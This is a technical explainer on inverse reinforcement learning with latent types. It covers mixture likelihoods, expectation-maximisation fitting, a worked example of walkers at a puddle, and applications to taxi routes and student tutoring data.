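# Inverse reinforcement learning with latent human types

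## Inferring what people want from what they do, when people differ

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what someone wants from a record of what they did. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which gives each situation and action a number for how much the agent wants it, and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL starts with the behaviour and searches for the reward function. Engineers use it when a goal is easier to show than to write down. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe the largest published use they know of. A team working on Google Maps fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and route quality improved by 16 to 24 per cent.

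The people who make 110 million trips want different things from a road. Some will sit in traffic to avoid a hill, and some prefer scenery. Most IRL methods assume that everyone in the data shares one goal. Models with latent types instead fit several reward functions at once, together with a hidden variable, the type, that indicates which one each person follows. Nobody labels the people beforehand, so the method has to infer both the types and the rewards from the same records. Machine-learning researchers mostly call this multi-intention IRL. Economists have fitted closely related models for decades under the name unobserved heterogeneity.

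### Decisions, policies and rewards

Nearly all of this work describes a person's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the standard definition, in which an MDP has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s,a)$ for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ under action $a$, a reward function $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of a person's states and actions.

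Actions have consequences later on, so the immediate reward is a poor guide to what a person will do. What counts is the total the person can expect:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

$V(s')$ is the value of continuing from the next state. A commuter who walks down an ugly street because it leads to the station gets a low $r$ but a high $Q$ from that street.

The IRL problem is to find the reward function that best explains a set of trajectories, given the rest of this MDP. Ng and Russell (2000) posed the problem in this form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They called its central difficulty degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the same behaviour optimal. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes all behaviour optimal. To choose among the candidates, they used a rule of thumb that favours a reward function under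 which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible.

### Noisy choice and the likelihood

People are also inconsistent. The same person at the same corner goes left on Monday and right on Tuesday, and a strictly optimal policy, which almost always has a single best action in each state, cannot account for that. The usual repair is the Boltzmann choice model, in which better actions are exponentially more likely:

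$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

The rationality parameter is $\beta$. At $\beta = 0$ the person picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows the person's choices converge on the best action. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives a more concrete interpretation, in which each value of $\beta$ corresponds to an average shortfall from the best available reward, and a person who does worse than chance has a negative $\beta$.

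Economists derive the same formula differently. They assume that a person always takes the best option, but that her tastes include small shocks the observer cannot see. Rawat and Rust show that if the shocks follow the extreme value distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the choice probabilities are identical. The economists' version is helpful for thinking about types because it divides what the observer cannot see into shocks, which are new at every decision, and a type, which persists across decisions.

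Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls the Boltzmann model the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning and derives it from axioms. The model's form comes from the axiom of independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which the odds between two actions depend only on those two actions. This is reasonable when the options have little to do with each other but wrong when some are near-duplicates, as Pitis grants. Suppose a walker is indifferent between going round a puddle and going through it, and does each half the time. If a second path opens round the other side, a mirror image of the first, the model predicts that she will go round two times in three, even though her preferences have not changed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues more broadly that accurate inference of human values needs richer models of bounded rationality.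 Most work on latent types still uses the Boltzmann model.

Taking logarithms shows what behaviour can reveal under the model:

$$\log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a' \mid s)} = \beta\,\bigl[Q(s,a) - Q(s,a')\bigr]$$

Choices reveal only differences in $Q$ multiplied by $\beta$, so a careful person with mild preferences and a careless person with strong ones can behave identically. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that nobody can estimate $\beta$ without a known reward to calibrate it against. Researchers therefore often fix $\beta$ by hand. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that it is especially harmful to set $\beta$ too high, because the model then treats people's mistakes as evidence of what they want.

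Fitting then works by maximum likelihood. Write $\theta$ for the parameters of the reward function, and let person $i$ take action $a_{it}$ in state $s_{it}$ at time $t$. The likelihood of the data is the probability the model gives to everything everybody did:

$$L(\theta) = \prod_{i}\prod_{t} \pi_\theta(a_{it} \mid s_{it})$$

The pooled fit uses one $\theta$ for everybody. The algorithm picks a $\theta$, solves the MDP to get $Q$ and hence $\pi_\theta$, computes how probable the recorded actions are under $\pi_\theta$, and adjusts $\theta$ to make them more probable.

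### Walkers at a puddle

A simplified version of a grid world from *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) shows what goes wrong. In the original, one simulated expert walks to a goal avoiding all puddles and another ignores them.

Suppose walkers come to a fork where they can detour round a puddle or go straight through it. Both ways lead to the same place, so nothing later depends on the choice and $Q$ is just the immediate reward. An observer watches each walker choose three times. Half the walkers are type A and take the detour 90 per cent of the time, while the other half are type B and take it 20 per cent of the time. The observer does not know that there are types.

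With $\beta = 1$, the reward gap, meaning the reward of the detour minus the reward of going straight, equals the log-odds of a detour. The gap is $\log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$ for type A and $\log(0.2/0.8) = -1.39$ for type B, so only type A prefers the detour.

Walkers take the detour on 55 per cent of all crossings, so the pooled fit gives a gap of $\log(0.55/0.45) = 0.20$, a slight preference for the detour that no walker has. This is wrong even as an estimate of the population average, because the two true gaps average 0.41. Pooling averages the choice probabilities and then converts the result to a gap. Probabilities change little with the gap when they are near 0 or 1, so type A's strong preference counts for less than its full size.

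The pooled fit also misdescribes behaviour that the observer has already seen. Suppose there are 2,000 walkers, 1,000 of each type. On average their records look like this:

| Detours in three crossings | Type A | Type B | All walkers | Pooled fit predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 512 | 513 | 182 |
| 1 | 27 | 384 | 411 | 668 |
| 2 | 243 | 96 | 339 | 817 |
| 3 | 729 | 8 | 737 | 333 |

The pooled model predicts that most walkers will have mixed records, but most make the same choice all three times. Because the model matches the overall share of detours exactly, an analyst who checked only that share would not notice how badly it predicts individual behavior.

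Ignoring latent types can cause large errors in estimates from real data. Chen, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2026), in *Sequential Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Heterogeneity*, modelled household purchases of cola, with up to ten latent types in each of three income groups. Leaving out the types understated households' sensitivity to a product's price by up to about 85 per cent, and the compensation they would need for a soda tax by up to about 90 per cent. Those are the worst cases, but a government that used the model without types to set a tax could badly misjudge its effects.

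### Why not fit each person separately?

If people differ, the obvious response is to run IRL separately for each person, which works well with enough data. After a hundred crossings per walker, the standard error on the gap would be about 0.33 for a type A walker and about 0.25 for a type B walker, small enough to distinguish type A's gap of 2.20 from type B's gap of −1.39.

With three crossings per walker, the method fails completely, because no walker gets an estimate near either true value. A walker who detours every time has estimated odds of three to nothing, and the logarithm of those odds is infinite, so the estimated gap is infinite too. For a walker who never detours, the estimate is minus infinity. In the table, 1,250 of the 2,000 walkers fall into one of these two groups. The remaining 750 get an estimated gap of 0.69 if they detoured twice and −0.69 if they detoured once.

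Richer problems need even more data, since a reward function with twenty features has twenty weights to estimate. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) starts from this problem. Learning each reward from scratch takes many demonstrations, but a model that has already learned how a family of related tasks varies can infer the reward for a new task from a single demonstration. The same idea applies to people. Data from other walkers helps show what types of walker there are, and three crossings may then be enough to identify this walker's type, though they are far too few to estimate her preferences from scratch.

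Babeş-Vroman and colleagues compared the three options in a simulated highway, where a person imitated four styles of driving. A learner that sorted the earlier trajectories into clusters, then placed a new driver among the clusters, scored higher on that driver's reward than a learner that used only the new driver's trajectory or one that pooled all the trajectories. More recently, Islam (2026), in *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, fitted latent reward types to 53 demonstrations from students using a probability tutor, and predicted the students' decisions better than the competing methods did.

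But splitting people into types leaves fewer demonstrations for learning each type's reward function, and *Strategy Discovery and Mixture in Lifelong Learning from Heterogeneous Demonstration* (2022) points out that this makes the ambiguity about rewards worse. One way to reduce the problem is to give everyone a shared reward for the task and let only a smaller, personal part vary. For the walkers, the shared part might be getting home and the personal part a dislike of puddles.

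### The mixture likelihood

A latent-type model sits between one reward for all and one reward each. It is a mixture model, meaning that each person comes from one of several distributions and carries no label saying which. Suppose there are $K$ types. Type $k$ has its own reward function $r_k$, from which the Boltzmann model gives a policy $\pi_k$. It also has a mixing weight $\rho_k$, its share of the population, and the weights add up to 1. Let $D_i$ be everything on record about person $i$, with $j$ counting that person's trajectories and $t$ the steps within each. Then

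$$P(D_i) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \rho_k \prod_{j}\prod_{t} \pi_k(a_{ijt} \mid s_{ijt})$$

The probability of person $i$'s whole record, $P(D_i)$, is the average of its probability under each type, weighted by how common the types are. The likelihood of the full data set is the product of $P(D_i)$ over people.

If a walker detours on all three occasions, that record has probability $0.9^3 = 0.729$ for type A and $0.2^3 = 0.008$ for type B, so the mixture gives it $0.5 \times 0.729 + 0.5 \times 0.008 = 0.369$. The pooled fit gives it $0.55^3 = 0.166$. The pooled fit does better on a walker who detours twice and then goes straight, giving that record 0.136 compared with the mixture's 0.057. But most walkers make the same choice all three times, and the mixture gains far more on them than it loses on the others. Over all 2,000 walkers, its log-likelihood is higher by about 619, an enormous margin for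 two extra parameters.

The sum over types makes these models awkward to fit. Its logarithm does not split into separate terms, as the logarithm of a product would, so one cannot estimate each type's reward independently of the others.

### A type for each trip, or for each person

In the formula above, all of a person's trajectories sit inside the sum, under a single type. Chen and colleagues use a model of this sort: nature draws the type once, at the start, and it stays put for as long as the data run. The model of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues attaches the type to the trajectory instead. Their motivating case is a driver who is going to the shops one day and wants to get there safely, and who is late for a meeting the next. With a type per trajectory, the sum moves inside the product:

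$$P(D_i) = \prod_{j}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \rho_k \prod_{t} \pi_k(a_{ijt} \mid s_{ijt})$$

With this change, the model can no longer detect types among the walkers. Each crossing is a trajectory with one choice in it, so every factor in the product is $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.55$. The model therefore makes exactly the same predictions as the pooled fit, and no amount of data could distinguish the two. All the evidence for types in the table comes from the same walker tending to repeat her choice, and a model that draws a fresh type at each crossing cannot use that evidence.

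Long trajectories avoid this problem because each one contains many choices that reflect the same intention. For example, we can learn a good deal about a walker from one walk across a whole grid of puddles. Assigning a type to each trajectory therefore suits long records from people whose purposes change between outings, while assigning a type to each person suits short, repeated records from people whose tastes are stable. The *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) instead assigns an intention to each step, so the intention can change partway through a trajectory.

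Wrongly assuming that each person has a fixed type is no safer. Suppose A and B in the example were moods, and each walker was equally likely to be in either mood at each crossing. The records would then follow the last column of the table, and a person-level fit would produce a single type of walker with a gap of 0.20, which is wrong for both moods.

People may also repeat a choice out of habit, whatever their type. A walker may take the detour today because she got used to it by taking it yesterday. Chen and colleagues credit the economist James Heckman with stressing, in 1981, the distinction between this kind of dependence on one's own past and stable differences between people. An intervention can help distinguish the two. If the council fences off the puddle for a month, a walker with a habit may keep taking the detour after the fence is removed, while a type B walker goes back to walking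 through the water. A latent-type model can allow for habit only if the state includes what the person did before; otherwise it will attribute the effects of habit to preferences.

### What a type can stand for

The mixture formula needs a policy for each type, and it works equally well whatever makes the policies differ. So far, types have differed in their reward functions. They could instead share a reward function and differ in the rationality parameter, with some people more careful than others. According to Babeş-Vroman and colleagues, much of the earlier work on learning from several experts made that assumption. Types could also differ in patience, as in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024), where the experts share one reward function but have different discount factors. In *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*,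 Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026) let a type cover a person's strategy as well as their goal.

People can also differ in their beliefs and skills. A type B walker may dislike wet feet as much as anyone but wrongly think the puddle is an inch deep, or she may be able to jump it. In either case, the observer sees a detour 20 per cent of the time and infers a gap of −1.39. Rawat and Rust give an example from professional tennis in which researchers could attribute poor play to mistaken beliefs, but only because they could take it as known that a server wants to win the game. For most behaviour, researchers can't take the reward as known.

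A difference in rationality alone explains type B poorly. With a shared reward gap of 2.20, carelessness can lower a walker's detour rate from 90 per cent towards 50, but no further. A rate of 20 per cent would require a $\beta$ of about −0.63, which would mean she consistently tends to choose what she likes less. Differences in belief or skill could still explain type B, so it is safest to treat a fitted type as a pattern of behaviour until some further assumption ties it to a value.

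A type can also be a number on a scale. If dislike of puddles varies smoothly from person to person, the sum over $K$ types becomes an integral over a continuous distribution:

$$P(D_i) = \int \rho(z) \prod_{j}\prod_{t} \pi_z(a_{ijt} \mid s_{ijt})\,dz$$

Such integrals rarely have a closed-form solution, so the computer has to approximate them, for instance by simulation. Using a handful of discrete types takes less computation and is much easier to interpret. But a model with two types will divide people into two groups even if their tastes vary smoothly, and readers can mistake those groups for a real division in the population. The modeller also has to choose the number of types, $K$, and Mone and colleagues note that the true number is often unavailable.

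### Where the models come from

Economists worked out most of this first. Daniel McFadden's 1973 work on discrete choice supplied the random-utility model behind the Boltzmann formula, and John Rust extended it in 1987 to decisions that unfold over time. Economists then added types, because panel data on the same people over many years showed persistent differences between them. Keane and Wolpin (1997), in *The Career Decisions of Young Men*, fitted a model of schooling, work and choice of occupation to eleven years of records on young American men. The model included endowments that the researchers could not observe, which are closer to skills than to tastes. According to Chen and colleagues, these endowments explained 90 per cent of the variance in the men's lifetime utility.

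IRL developed separately, out of control theory and artificial intelligence, and most work in its first decade inferred a single reward function per data set. Then in 2011, Babeş-Vroman and colleagues used the expectation-maximisation algorithm to cluster unlabelled trajectories by the reward functions that best explained them. The same year, Christos Dimitrakakis and Constantin Rothkopf published a Bayesian treatment of learning several reward functions together.

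## Fitting types and rewards by expectation-maximisation

The analyst knows neither the walkers' types nor the reward functions, but knowing either would make the other easy to estimate. If she knew the types, she could split the walkers into two groups, run ordinary IRL on each, and get the mixing weights by counting. If she knew each type's reward function and mixing weight, she could use Bayes' rule to compute the probability that a given walker belongs to each type.

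Expectation-maximisation (EM), which Dempster, Laird and Rubin set out in general form in 1977, gets round this by starting with guessed rewards. The analyst uses them to compute a probability for each badge, uses those probabilities to improve the rewards, and repeats. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues applied EM to IRL in 2011, and many later methods are variations on their algorithm.

### The two steps

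The analyst first picks the number of types, $K$, and draws random starting values for the mixing weights $\rho_k$ and the reward parameters $\theta_k$. In the 2011 version the reward is a weighted sum of features, $r_\theta(s,a) = \theta^\top \phi(s,a)$, where $\phi(s,a)$ lists facts such as whether a square contains a puddle.

The E-step computes the type posteriors. Write $w_{ik}$ for the probability that person $i$ belongs to type $k$, given the current guesses:

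$$w_{ik} = \frac{\rho_k \prod_{t} \pi_k(a_{it} \mid s_{it})}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} \rho_l \prod_{t} \pi_l(a_{it} \mid s_{it})}$$

This is Bayes' rule, with the mixing weight as the prior and the probability of the person's actions as the likelihood. The mixing weight appears only once, however long the record is. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues compute a posterior for each trajectory. For the walkers, the product covers all three crossings, so that a type is assigned to each person rather than each crossing. The algebra is otherwise the same.

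The M-step refits the parameters, using the posteriors as weights. With $N$ people,

$$\rho_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} w_{ik}, \qquad \theta_k = \arg\max_{\theta} \sum_i w_{ik} \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_{it} \mid s_{it})$$

Each type's new mixing weight is its average posterior across people. The analyst refits each type's reward by running IRL on the whole data set, weighting each person's data by their posterior $w_{ik}$ for that type. With two types, a walker whose posterior for type A is 0.8 gets a weight of 0.8 when the analyst refits type A and 0.2 when she refits type B.

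To see where these formulas come from, suppose for a moment that the analyst does know the types. The log-likelihood is then a sum of terms $\log \rho_k + \log P(D_i \mid \theta_k)$, one for each person, with $k$ set to that person's type. The awkward sum inside the logarithm has gone. Since she doesn't know the types, she averages this expression over them, using the posteriors from the E-step:

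$$\sum_{k}\sum_i w_{ik} \log \rho_k + \sum_k \sum_i w_{ik} \log P(D_i \mid \theta_k)$$

The mixing weights appear only in the first half and the rewards only in the second, so she can maximise the two halves separately. The second half also splits into a separate term for each type's $\theta_k$. For each person, $\log P(D_i \mid \theta_k)$ is the sum of $\log \pi_k(a_{it} \mid s_{it})$ over their actions, which is what ordinary maximum-likelihood IRL adds up. If every person had a weight of 1, the M-step for a type would be the pooled fit. An IRL program that accepts a weight for each trajectory can therefore perform the M-step without changes.

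It may not be obvious that going round this loop improves anything. The reason is an inequality that holds for any positive weights that add up to 1 for each person:

$$\log P(D_i) \;\ge\; \sum_k w_{ik} \log \frac{\rho_k\, P(D_i \mid \theta_k)}{w_{ik}}$$

The E-step sets the weights to the type posteriors, which makes the two sides equal. The M-step then maximises the right-hand side, summed over people. The left-hand side is always at least as large, so the likelihood of the data never falls from one iteration to the next.

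For the argument to hold, the M-step only has to improve the right-hand side, not maximise it. This matters because the M-step takes the most computation. Every time Babeş-Vroman and colleagues adjusted the reward weights, they had to recompute $Q$ with 100 sweeps through the MDP, and they had to do this for each type. The *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* avoids much of this computation by using an IRL method that solves each weighted problem in closed form.

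### One iteration with the walkers

For the 2,000 walkers in the earlier table, the analyst guesses that the two types are equally common, and that type A detours 70 per cent of the time and type B 40 per cent. For a walker with three detours, the E-step gives a posterior probability of type A of $0.7^3 / (0.7^3 + 0.4^3) = 0.343/0.407 = 0.84$. The table below gives this posterior for each kind of record, at both the guessed rates and the true rates of 90 and 20 per cent.

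| Detours in three crossings | Walkers | Probability of type A, first guess | Probability of type A, true values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 513 | 0.11 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 411 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 339 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 737 | 0.84 | 0.99 |

The M-step multiplies the number of walkers in each row by the first-guess posterior and sums the results. Type A gets the equivalent of about 1,008 walkers, who made 3,025 crossings and took about 2,399 detours, so its new detour rate is $2{,}399/3{,}025 = 0.79$. Type B gets the rest, and its new rate is 0.30. IRL here only means taking the log-odds of these rates, which gives reward gaps of 1.34 for type A and −0.83 for type B. The first guesses were equivalent to gaps of 0.85 and −0.41, and the true gaps are 2.20 and −1.39, so one iteration has moved both gaps more than a third of the way to their true values.

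| Iteration | Type A's detour rate | Type B's detour rate | Share of type A | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.500 | −3,901 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.504 | −3,659 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.23 | 0.509 | −3,530 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.20 | 0.510 | −3,511 |
| True values | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.500 | −3,510 |

EM needs many more iterations to cover the remaining distance, because it slows down as it nears a peak. It reaches the true values exactly only because the table contains average records. With a real sample of 2,000 walkers, it would end up close to them.

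Some uncertainty remains even with perfect estimates. Of the 339 walkers with two detours, 243 are type A and 96 are type B, but their records look the same. The correct posterior probability of type A is therefore 0.72 for each of them, and labelling them all type A would misclassify 96 people.

Suppose instead that the analyst starts both types at the same detour rate, say 0.5. Every record is then equally probable under either type, so every walker's posterior equals the mixing weight. The M-step therefore fits both types to the same mix of walkers and gives both a rate of 0.55, the overall share of detours, which is also the pooled fit. Because the types are still identical at the next E-step, their rates stay at 0.55 in every later iteration.

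EM needs a random start so that the types differ at the outset, but a tiny difference is enough. If the types start at 0.551 and 0.549, the difference roughly doubles with each iteration at first. The growth factor is the variance of the number of detours per walker (1.48) divided by the variance it would have if everybody detoured 55 per cent of the time (0.74). Walkers who repeat their choices raise the first variance, and this excess is the evidence for types. With only one crossing per walker, the two variances are equal and the growth factor is 1, so the types never move apart. A random start doesn't help in that case because the data contain no information about types.

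### Tests with known intentions

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues first tried the algorithm on their five-by-five puddle grid, using five trajectories from the expert who avoided the puddles and seven from the one who ignored them. They set $K$ to 5 to allow more clusters than experts, ran ten iterations, and then matched the clusters to the experts by hand.

EM sorted the clear cases correctly. One trajectory could have come from either expert, and after the first iteration EM gave it a 0.3 probability of coming from the puddle-avoider. Only two of the five clusters' policies were distinct, and the other three were copies.

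The copies are harmless if the analyst spots them. Splitting type A into two identical clusters, each with half the mixing weight, leaves the likelihood unchanged, and EM cannot separate clusters once they are identical. But an analyst who doesn't compare the policies would report five kinds of walker and understate how common each real kind was. Copies are easy to recognise by eye with two policies on 25 squares, but much harder with twenty features and noisy estimates. Bayesian models based on the Dirichlet process instead infer the number of types along with the other parameters.

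The second test was the simulated highway, which had three lanes, an off-road strip on each side, and other cars. The driver could go left, go right or stay in lane. In the four driving styles, the driver either avoided collisions or hit every car, and either stayed on the road or didn't care about leaving it. The recordings lasted from ten seconds to two minutes. The researchers fitted six clusters, then scored the result on a new trajectory from a driver who avoided collisions but didn't care about leaving the road.

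They also tried other IRL methods in the M-step, seven in all. The two that maximise a likelihood did best, as expected from the derivation, since the M-step is meant to maximise a likelihood and the other five methods optimise something else.

This is good evidence that EM can recover sharply different goals, but weak evidence about how well it works on different people, because one person produced all the data by following instructions. The four "drivers" had the same reflexes and understanding of the simulator, and differed only in their assigned goals. Real drivers differ in all three, and few have a goal as extreme as hitting every car.

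### Measuring how wrong a fitted reward is

When researchers know the true rewards, as in a simulation, they can ask how much harm the errors in a fitted reward would do. The usual measure is the expected value difference (EVD), which Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *LiMIIRL*, credit to Levine, Popović and Koltun. Let $r$ be the true reward and $\hat r$ the fitted one, and write $\pi^*_r$ for the policy that is best under $r$. Then

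$$\text{EVD}(r, \hat r) = \mathbb{E}_{s_0}\bigl[V_r^{\pi^*_r}(s_0) - V_r^{\pi^*_{\hat r}}(s_0)\bigr]$$

where $s_0$ is the starting state and both values use the true reward. It is the amount a person loses, by her own lights, if someone optimises the fitted reward on her behalf.

The pooled fit gave the walkers a gap of 0.20 in favour of the detour, so acting on it means always taking the detour. Type A walkers, who prefer it, lose nothing, but type B walkers lose 1.39 at every crossing. After one iteration of EM, the fitted gaps of 1.34 and −0.83 are still far from the true values, but they have the right signs, so the EVD is already zero for both types.

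EVD therefore ignores errors that do not change the best action, but those errors can matter later. If the council offers to fill in the puddle for a fee, it needs to know how much people dislike the water. An EVD of zero on the original crossing does not mean the estimate of that dislike is accurate.

With several types there is a further problem, because nothing says which fitted type corresponds to which true type, and there may be different numbers of them. Snoswell and colleagues match them up in whichever way gives the lowest total loss:

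$$\min_{m} \sum_{i,j} m_{ij}\, \text{EVD}(r_i, \hat r_j)$$

Here $m_{ij}$ is the share of the population that belongs to true type $i$ and is matched to fitted type $j$. Summing $m_{ij}$ over $j$ must give the true mixing weight of type $i$, and summing over $i$ must give the fitted weight of type $j$. For the walkers, the pooled fit scores $0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 1.39 = 0.69$. A fit that recovered the rewards perfectly but put 60 per cent of walkers in type A would score 0.14, because it would treat a tenth of the population as the wrong type. Snoswell and colleagues call this measure the generalised EVD. Like the original EVD, it requires the true rewards, so nobody can compute it for real people.

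### Local optima

EM never lowers the likelihood from one step to the next, so it stops at a local maximum, possibly a poor one, that depends on where it started. With three real types, for example, EM might merge two into one cluster and split the third between the other two clusters. Any small change to this arrangement lowers the likelihood, so EM stays there, even though a quite different arrangement would have a higher likelihood.

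Snoswell and colleagues measured how much a random start harms EM's results, using randomly generated grid worlds in which a traveller crosses from the bottom to the top through lanes of different terrain. Each of the three types of traveller had a favourite terrain with a penalty of 1 per step, while the others had a penalty of 10. One move in ten went astray at random. They fitted 100 unlabelled trajectories in each of 100 worlds, gave EM the correct number of types, and compared a random start with their own method, which clusters the trajectories first. They also fitted the rewards using the true labels. Lower is better in every column.

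| Start | Iterations | Negative log-likelihood, new data | Clustering error | Generalised EVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 17.2 | 20.05 | 0.13 | 6.75 |
| Clustered | 3.4 | 19.65 | 0.03 | 3.70 |
| True labels | none | 19.65 | 0.04 | 3.65 |

The clustering error is 0 when the posteriors match the true types and about 1 when they are no better than chance. Rewards learned from a random start had nearly twice the generalised EVD of those learned from a clustered start, though the confidence intervals overlap slightly. The difference in likelihood was small and well within its margin of error.

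This is a problem with real data, where the likelihood is the only one of the three quality measures that can be observed. The standard remedy for local optima, running EM from many random starts and keeping the result with the highest likelihood, works when bad peaks are clearly lower than good ones. Here the researchers found many peaks of almost the same height with very different rewards, so picking the highest gives much less protection.

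### Clustering the trajectories first

LiMIIRL addresses this by clustering the trajectories to choose a starting point for EM. It represents each trajectory by a feature vector, $\phi(\tau)$, which is the discounted sum of the features along it. A standard clustering algorithm such as k-means then sorts these vectors into $K$ groups. The size of each group determines its starting mixing weight, and running IRL on the group gives its starting reward. A variant saves computation by skipping IRL and using each group's average feature vector as its starting reward weights.

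For the walkers, the feature vector is the number of detours. K-means with two groups puts walkers with two or three detours in one group and those with none or one in the other. The detour rates in the two groups are 0.90 and 0.15, a much better starting point for EM than 0.70 and 0.40. The second rate is too low because the hard split puts type B walkers with two or three detours in the first group. EM then raises that rate towards 0.20.

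Snoswell and colleagues prove that this start is good if the types are distinct enough. Their separation condition says, roughly, that most of the trajectories a type produces are typical of it, and that a typical trajectory resembles the type's other typical trajectories more than it resembles anything the type would not produce. Resemblance here is the dot product of two feature vectors. So a typical trajectory $\tau$ of type $k$ has to satisfy

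$$\phi(\tau)^\top\bigl(\phi(\tau_1) - \phi(\tau_2)\bigr) \ge d$$

whenever $\tau_1$ is typical of type $k$ and $\tau_2$ is outside its repertoire, for some margin $d > 0$. The typical trajectories also have to lie close together, and the clustering algorithm has to put most trajectories in the right group.

If $\delta$ is the share of trajectories it gets wrong, the theorem says that the first E-step will change the type posteriors by no more than

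$$\varepsilon = 2\delta + (1-\delta)\,\frac{2(K-1)}{b + K - 1}$$

on average, where the change for each trajectory is summed over types. The quantity $b$ grows exponentially with the margin, so for well-separated types the second term all but disappears.

The paper calls such a start "near-optimal", but a small $\varepsilon$ means only that EM has almost stopped moving, so the start is close to some resting point of the algorithm. The rewards may still be far from the true ones, since two identical types at 0.55 are also a resting point. The evidence that clustering leads to good resting points comes from the experiments, while some spectral clustering methods have guarantees about the true types.

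The condition is also stricter than it looks. The walkers do not satisfy it, because either type can produce any of the four records, but clustering still gives an excellent starting point for fitting them. In simulations, Snoswell and colleagues made more of the travellers' moves go astray, so that the types overlapped more. Every method got worse, but starting from k-means still generally did better than a random start. Starting from k-means also did better than a softer clustering method that gives each trajectory a probability of belonging to each group, especially when some types were rare.

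The test on real data used GPS records of taxis in Porto, Portugal. The road network had 292,604 segments and 594,933 possible turns, and 24 features described the type of road, the number of lanes and the part of the city. The researchers fitted three types to 1,000 trips at a time and tested them on 8,000 others. Starting from clusters and running IRL on each one reduced the average fitting time from 198 minutes to 68. The likelihood on new trips was the same as with a random start, and the rewards were mostly similar. The less computationally intensive variant saved no time, which the researchers attributed to taxi trips badly violating the separation condition.

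They report that 85 to 90 per cent of drivers shared a preference for roads with higher speed limits, and that the remaining types favoured the eastern suburbs or other kinds of road. The true types are unknown, so this can't be checked directly. The model assigns a type to each trip, so the 85 to 90 per cent is a share of trips rather than of drivers. They also point out that a taxi driver may choose a route because the passenger asked for the cheapest or the fastest one. Some of the "driving styles" could therefore reflect passengers' preferences.

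### Students, and how to check types nobody can see

Two studies inferred types from the behaviour of real students, without type labels. In *Student Subtyping via EM-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2020), 127 students each spent about two hours with a computer tutor for probability. At each step, a student could solve the problem or have the tutor show the solution. The researchers condensed 142 measurements of students' progress, speed and use of hints into 432 discrete states, and fitted the choices with the 2011 algorithm. They started with two types and added more until a cluster was empty or the log-likelihood stopped changing much.

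The researchers ended up with three types, of 50, 64 and 13 students, and named them only after comparing test scores and study times. The "learning-oriented" students spent the longest on the tutor and gained the most, the "efficient-oriented" students spent less time, and the "no learning" group did not improve.

Yang and colleagues first checked these types by running the algorithm on three simulated tasks where they knew the true types. In two of the tasks every cluster was pure, meaning that all its trajectories came from a single true type, and average purity in the third was 96 per cent. In the third task, a car in a valley either parked at the bottom or climbed the hill on the right. To climb, it first had to roll back to the left to build up speed, so the two opposite goals could call for the same behaviour for a while, and EM mistook some of the climbing cars for parking ones. But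 the simulated types were designed to have very different goals, and each had 500 or 1,000 trajectories, so these results are little evidence of how well the method works on 127 students.

They also compared the likelihood of their clusters with that of clusters from other methods, such as grouping students by test score. Theirs was much higher, which is unsurprising because EM chooses its clusters to maximise the likelihood and the other methods don't.

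The test scores are a better check, because the algorithm did not use them. The three groups had similar scores beforehand but differed significantly in how much they gained. I would be more convinced if the difference depended less heavily on the 13 students in the last group.

The measure of gain divides the change in a student's score by the number of points she could still have gained, so a student who falls from 95 to 85 out of 100 scores −200 per cent. The "no learning" group had the highest average score beforehand (82, against 74 and 76), and its gains averaged −98 per cent with a standard deviation of 340. A few strong students who happened to do worse on the second test could produce figures like these.

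The name "learning-oriented" also implies a motive that the evidence doesn't establish. The algorithm grouped students by when they asked for help. The researchers then named the groups by their outcomes, but students who failed to learn may have wanted to learn as much as those who succeeded.

Islam used a later version of the same tutor and selected students more strictly. Of 128 students from two semesters, he kept the 53 who moved up to a higher third of the class between the tests or stayed in the top third, assuming their decisions were worth imitating. Before each problem, these students chose whether to solve it alone, solve it jointly with the tutor, or study a worked solution. His M-step learns each cluster's policy directly and leaves the reward implicit, so he could use all 142 measurements without condensing them into discrete states.

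EM found four clusters, of 25, 13, 11 and 4 students. They did not differ significantly in test scores, learning gains or study time. This is unsurprising because Islam had selected only students who had done well, but it means that outcomes could not help confirm the types, as they had seemed to do in the earlier study.

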